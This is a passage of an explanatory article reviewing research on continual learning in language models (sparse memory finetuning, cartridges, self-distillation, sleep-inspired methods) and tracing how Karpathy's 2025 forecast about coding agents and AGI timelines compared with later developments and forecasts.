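where *n* is how many of 1,000 batches of general text had used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 had used scores zero, since log 1 = 0, and training leaves it alone. The researchers updated the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step, or 0.05% of the pool.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, each in many paraphrases, and then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. With the sparse method, the model also learned the new facts at least as well as it did with the other two.

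On these figures, a separate LoRA for each person would be a poor basis for lasting memory. But the size of the gap depends on the training algorithm, and the headline comparison used a different one for LoRA than for the sparse method. When the researchers trained LoRA with the sparse method's algorithm, its score on the old questions fell by only about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09, although it also learned fewer of the new facts.

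The original method needs a model pretrained with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to existing models and again found little forgetting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up is a natural solution for trivia. They eventually want an agent that gets better at programming with experience, but they did not test this.

### Training on what the context provides

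In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a small KV cache, called a cartridge, for a given set of documents, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The software can load the cartridge whenever a user asks about those documents. Cartridges don't fit neatly into Karpathy's division, because they are produced by training but serve as working memory.

When the cache was trained to predict each next token in the documents, the model could recite the text perfectly using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it could do little else with the text. The researchers then had the model write conversations about the documents, and trained the cache until the model answered as it would with the full text in its context. On long-document tests, this performed as well as having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. An 8-billion-weight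 Llama model translated Kalamang, a language with few speakers, better with a cache trained this way on a 484,000-token textbook than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in its context.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, applied the same idea to the weights. One model plays two parts. The teacher has the question *x* and some helpful material *c*, such as a worked example, in its context. The student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's, reducing the difference

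$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big),$$

a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. (In practice, the measure worked better with the two sides swapped.) This comes close to Karpathy's description of sleep, since what the model could do with the text in front of it becomes what it does without.

The researchers tried it on a 7-billion-weight model from 2024, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, test whether the model can use the facts as well as repeat them.

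| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The model also learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as it learned the next. Shenfeld and colleagues still found some loss of older abilities.

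These results also bear on Karpathy's worry about variety, because the student trains on its own answers. A model that had only narrowed to its most likely answers would do better on a first attempt but gain little when allowed many. On the skill tasks, the gains held when the model was allowed up to 128 attempts. This is reassuring about a short course of training, but it is little evidence about the effects of training for years.

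Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, and its results depend on how well the model uses its context. It scored lower than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The student model also sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text.

### Methods named after sleep

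*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same amnesia comparison as Karpathy and follows his outline closely. In the first stage, consolidation, the method activates new weights and trains them to reproduce what faster-changing parts of the network have learned, to preserve what older weights store. In the second, called dreaming, the model generates synthetic data to practise the new knowledge.

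In one test, the model trained on a passage and then answered questions without it. It got 31.9% right before training, 33.4% after plain fine-tuning on the passage, and 48.9% after the full method. Without the synthetic data from dreaming, it got only 35.7% right, so that data accounted for most of the gain. Even with the full method, the model got more than half the questions wrong, and SEAL, an earlier method, had already reached 46.7%.

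Consolidation made more difference when the model had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in sequence. A model that relied only on its context lost most of its gains, while a version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Cartridges did worse than context alone on at least one of the languages.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use "sleep" for something more temporary. Before the software clears the KV cache, their model goes over the recent context several times and stores the result in "fast weights", a part of the network that changes during use. More passes gave better results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026) noted that this evidence came from purpose-built synthetic datasets, and examined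 whether the method helps models trained on ordinary web text.

Karpathy had told Patel that he kept seeing papers with ideas like these, but that someone still had to make one work in full generality at the scale of a leading AI company. The published experiments fall well short of that. They mostly use models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and they cover a few hundred passages or a few skills, whereas a colleague accumulates months of mixed experience.

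### What products do

Products that remember their users mostly do it with saved notes. ChatGPT's Memory feature, which Karpathy called a primordial version of what could be, saves information from conversations and supplies it as context in later ones. A more recent example is Grok Bot, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, used for the job that Patel had described to Amodei. According to a sponsor's message from September on the page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Grok Bot reads the transcript of each rough cut and suggests edits using a file of Patel's preferences. The advertisement isn't evidence of quality, but it shows that the memory is in a file the model reads, while the weights stay unchanged. In the episode, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still spoke of continual learning as a problem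 that researchers might fail to solve.

The start-up Engram does change weights. Its founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train small add-ons, including LoRAs, for individual teams, using each team's documents and conversations with AI agents. They name Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. Co-founder Dan Biderman says that a model trained this way can need 100 times fewer tokens, because it no longer has to search for and reread the same material. The figure comes from the company selling the method, and it measures token use rather than how well the model has learned.

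Biderman doesn't expect weights to replace notes. He likens a model's notes to the sticky notes a person keeps at work, and says the hard part is deciding what a model should internalize and what it should look up. Facts that change often are difficult to train into weights but easy to correct in a notes file.

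## Agents and AGI timelines: what Karpathy predicted and what followed

Karpathy thought AI agents would need another ten years of work, partly because they lacked continual learning. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy told Patel that "the decade of agents" was more accurate.

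Karpathy used Claude and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive, but he held them to a higher standard, that an agent should be something you would employ like an intern. He asked when Patel would prefer to give his employees' work to Claude or Codex, and answered that for now the agents just don't work. In his view, they aren't intelligent enough, can't handle enough kinds of input besides text, can't operate a computer as a person does, and don't remember what anyone tells them.

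### Where the ten years come from

The memory analogy applies only to the last of those deficits. If the weights stay fixed and every session starts with an empty context window, an agent can't learn a job over time as an intern does. That is a good reason to think agents were missing something in 2025, but it doesn't help predict how long the fix will take.

Patel asked why Karpathy expected ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy replied that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

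Some of that experience came from attempts to build agents too early. From about 2013, researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on Atari games, and OpenAI also worked on games in its early years. Karpathy's project there was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which nobody had at the time. Karpathy concluded that a prerequisite can be missing without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz agreed, but added that progress tends to come quickly once the groundwork exists.

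Karpathy also expects the next ten years to look much like the last ten. A few years ago he rebuilt a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits and applied 33 years of better algorithms to it. This halved the error, but to go further he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that everything has to improve together and that no single advance dominates. Mowshowitz thought this forecast might be their fundamental disagreement. He found it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because the field has far more money and AI is already speeding up AI research.

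Mowshowitz called a decade an eternity for working agents but a less odd estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The interview leaves some doubt about which Karpathy meant. Patel's title says AGI is a decade away, but the exchange about ten years concerns agents. Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as people. He noted that most people now exclude physical work, and he guessed that the remaining work makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. An agent that could fill any office job would be close to AGI in this narrower sense, so the two estimates largely coincide. After the interview, Karpathy applied the ten years to AGI as well.

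### nanochat

Karpathy had direct experience to support one part of his forecast. That week he had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT clone from start to finish. According to Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, anyone can train the model in four hours for about $100 on a rented machine with eight graphics processors. Karpathy spent a little over a month writing the code and posted that Claude Code and Codex had been "net unhelpful".

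His example was a piece of plumbing. When eight processors train one model, each holds a full copy and works on a different share of the text, so each computes a different gradient *gᵢ*, the direction in which to adjust the weights. The copies would drift apart if each followed its own gradient, so the processors exchange results and all apply the average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i$$

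PyTorch, the programming library that nanochat uses, has a standard container called Distributed Data Parallel, which wraps the model and automatically synchronizes the gradients while the processors are still computing them. Karpathy didn't need it because he had written his own synchronization routine and put it in the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept trying to make him use the container anyway. They also filled the code with error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions.

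Coding agents were more useful where the work was ordinary or easy to check. Karpathy let them write part of the code that generates a report. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer in Rust, a language he was new to, because he already had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two versions.

Karpathy blamed the agents' failures on too much memory of how people online typically write such code. Patel pointed out that many forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI automating AI research, the kind of programming where the agents had done worst. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

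The episode fits his memory analogy badly. His custom routine was in the code the agents were working on, while the standard container came only from their training. If text in the context works like working memory, the agents should have used his routine. Instead they followed the habit from training, much as Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model did with its fictional celebrities.

Mowshowitz had seen the same behaviour but diagnosed it differently. In his view, a model is right to expect the standard container, because hardly anyone writes their own version, and the fault is that it keeps expecting the standard one even when told otherwise. On this view, developers should train models to give more weight to the context, and making them know less would not help.

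### The cognitive core

Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills a network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the network learn from its context and solve problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core. Such a model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He thinks people benefit from the same limitation, because a poor memory forces them to find general patterns.

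He guessed that a billion weights might be enough, compared with roughly a trillion in the best models of the time. He reasoned that a random page from a pretraining dataset is mostly garbage, such as stock ticker symbols, and that large models use most of their weights to compress it. An intelligent model could pick out the parts of the data that teach thinking, and developers could then train a large model on those parts and distil it into a small one.

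Patel asked why the core shouldn't be even smaller, since OpenAI's 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-20b was far better than the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion weights. Karpathy had no firm answer, but said the core should need "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", and that a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think if it is always looking things up. At Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per weight, a billion weights could hold about a seventh of the knowledge they estimate is in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined, which leaves room for a basic curriculum.

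Mowshowitz predicted that the hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. He wrote that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would be "kind of dumb" in practice, and he gave young people as an example. He also doubted that the garbage is useless, since developers could easily filter it out and have not. But he accepted that storing less knowledge saves computing, which is a reason to build small models even if knowledge does no harm.

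The factual tests described earlier partly support each of them. GPT-5 mini scored 40 points below GPT-5 when both answered from memory, but only 10 points below it with web search. But search helps only if a model can tell what is relevant, which can itself take knowledge, as with the opera house in the NoLiMa example.

### Reception

The press treated the interview as bad news for the industry. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported for Fortune that it had "sent shockwaves through the tech world", and quoted the head of a prediction-market company who thought that if this didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. The headline quoted Karpathy's remark that the models "are not there". He said this while discussing nanochat, in an answer in which he also called the models amazing. Understanding AI interpreted his comments as frustration with both extremes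 of the debate.

Willison noticed that much of the disagreement came from the word "agent". The day before, he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, defining agents as models that run tools in a loop to reach a goal. He wrote that agents that learn continually and replace human workers were "definitely" not happening in 2025, but that good coding agents had already arrived.

Karpathy clarified his position on X on 18 October. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch quoted him as saying that his timelines were "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at an AI house party in San Francisco, but "still quite optimistic" compared with those of AI deniers and sceptics. Schwarz welcomed this as a middle position, though his own view was closer to the partygoers'.

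Mowshowitz replied, "Do the math." If Karpathy's ten-year estimate was five to ten times as long as the party guests', they expected AGI in one to two years, between late 2026 and late 2027. Some prominent forecasts were in that range. According to Roytburg, Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, and Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 2030 as his date for AI that outdoes any human specialist, so Karpathy's estimate was only about twice as long as his.

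### What Karpathy said next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, less than six weeks after the interview. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) remembers it as the first model with which Claude Code usually got things right by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, did much the same for Codex.

Karpathy noticed the change while on a break in December. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March, as Willison records, he had built autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Five months earlier, agents had helped very little with the same project. But the task was now different, because each experiment produces a score showing whether a change helped, whereas Karpathy had judged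 the original code partly on style.

In a talk that April, Karpathy described what remained difficult. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) contains a transcript, which he had an AI model clean up. He said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent's code, and that agents "are like interns", which had been his standard in October. But he meant interns who need close supervision. An agent working on his app MenuGen had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often use different addresses for the two. And no model could help him reduce the training of a language model to the simplest possible program, which he calls microGPT.

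MicroGPT and nanochat are both unusual, pared-down code that the models kept getting wrong. In October Karpathy blamed too much memory, but in April he said that simplifying code was probably outside what reinforcement learning rewards, and that nothing fundamental prevented improvement. If he is right, a model could learn to write such code without losing any of its knowledge, which weakens the case for a cognitive core.

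In May Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He had found agents least suited to this kind of work. In June he praised Claude Fable 5, his new employer's model, writing that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap".

In the April talk, Karpathy gave no date for AGI and did not mention continual learning. No later statement from him on either subject has turned up, so it is unclear whether he still expects AGI to take until about 2035.

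### Measurements and forecasts since

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

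Karpathy had told Patel that he was tempted to reject this kind of measure altogether. It doesn't test his complaint about memory, because the model starts each task afresh, whereas an intern is valuable partly for what they learn in their first month.

Models also did worse where success was harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

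These weaknesses have not kept AI from speeding up research. METR's evaluators had unusual access to the company for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises their conclusion that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the finding counts against Karpathy's expectation of steady progress and against the reason he gave Patel for longer timelines.

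Some forecasters have since given much earlier dates than his.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | about 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI at least equal to top experts at virtually all mental work | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
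| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | superintelligence | 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), and agreed on more than their host had expected. Erdil's median date for full automation is later than Karpathy's date for AGI, but full automation is probably a higher bar, since Karpathy's definition of AGI excludes physical work.

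In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that forecasters are reading too much into METR's report on Anthropic. The report, which the AI Futures Project used in its forecast, is evidence that AI is automating AI research. Sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that matches experts in every field, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration.

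### Why coding agents improved

None of these accounts attributes the improvement to continual learning. Karpathy gives two reasons for it in an April 2026 post that Willison quotes. Developers can use reinforcement learning far more easily on code than on writing, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and they put most effort into code because businesses pay for it. This training happens before a model's release, so it isn't continual learning.

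Better software around the models also helped. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements that became reliable when paired with their harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop.

The agents use files for memory. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. The agent ran about 120 experiments, checked its changes against 974 tests and made the software 53% faster at its main task. Lütke released a plugin for such work that stores its progress in a file. Karpathy has agents compile his reading into a wiki that they update as he adds articles. Both methods resemble the note-keeping he proposed in May 2025.

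Longer contexts probably helped too, since Karpathy praised the new agents' coherence over long tasks, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better training. Developers also release new models every few months, which adds recent knowledge to the weights. But every customer gets the same weights, which contain nothing an agent learned on a particular job.

Continual learning remains a research problem in published work, though AI companies may have methods they haven't published. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, the host calls the subject one of the hottest topics while introducing the founders of Trajectory, a start-up working on it. The founders spend part of the talk discussing what to train into a model and what to leave to the harness.

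Karpathy was therefore wrong, at least about programming, that agents needed continual learning before they would work. In programming, the code, its tests and a file of notes hold most of what an agent has to remember. His objection still applies to jobs where people keep that knowledge in their heads.
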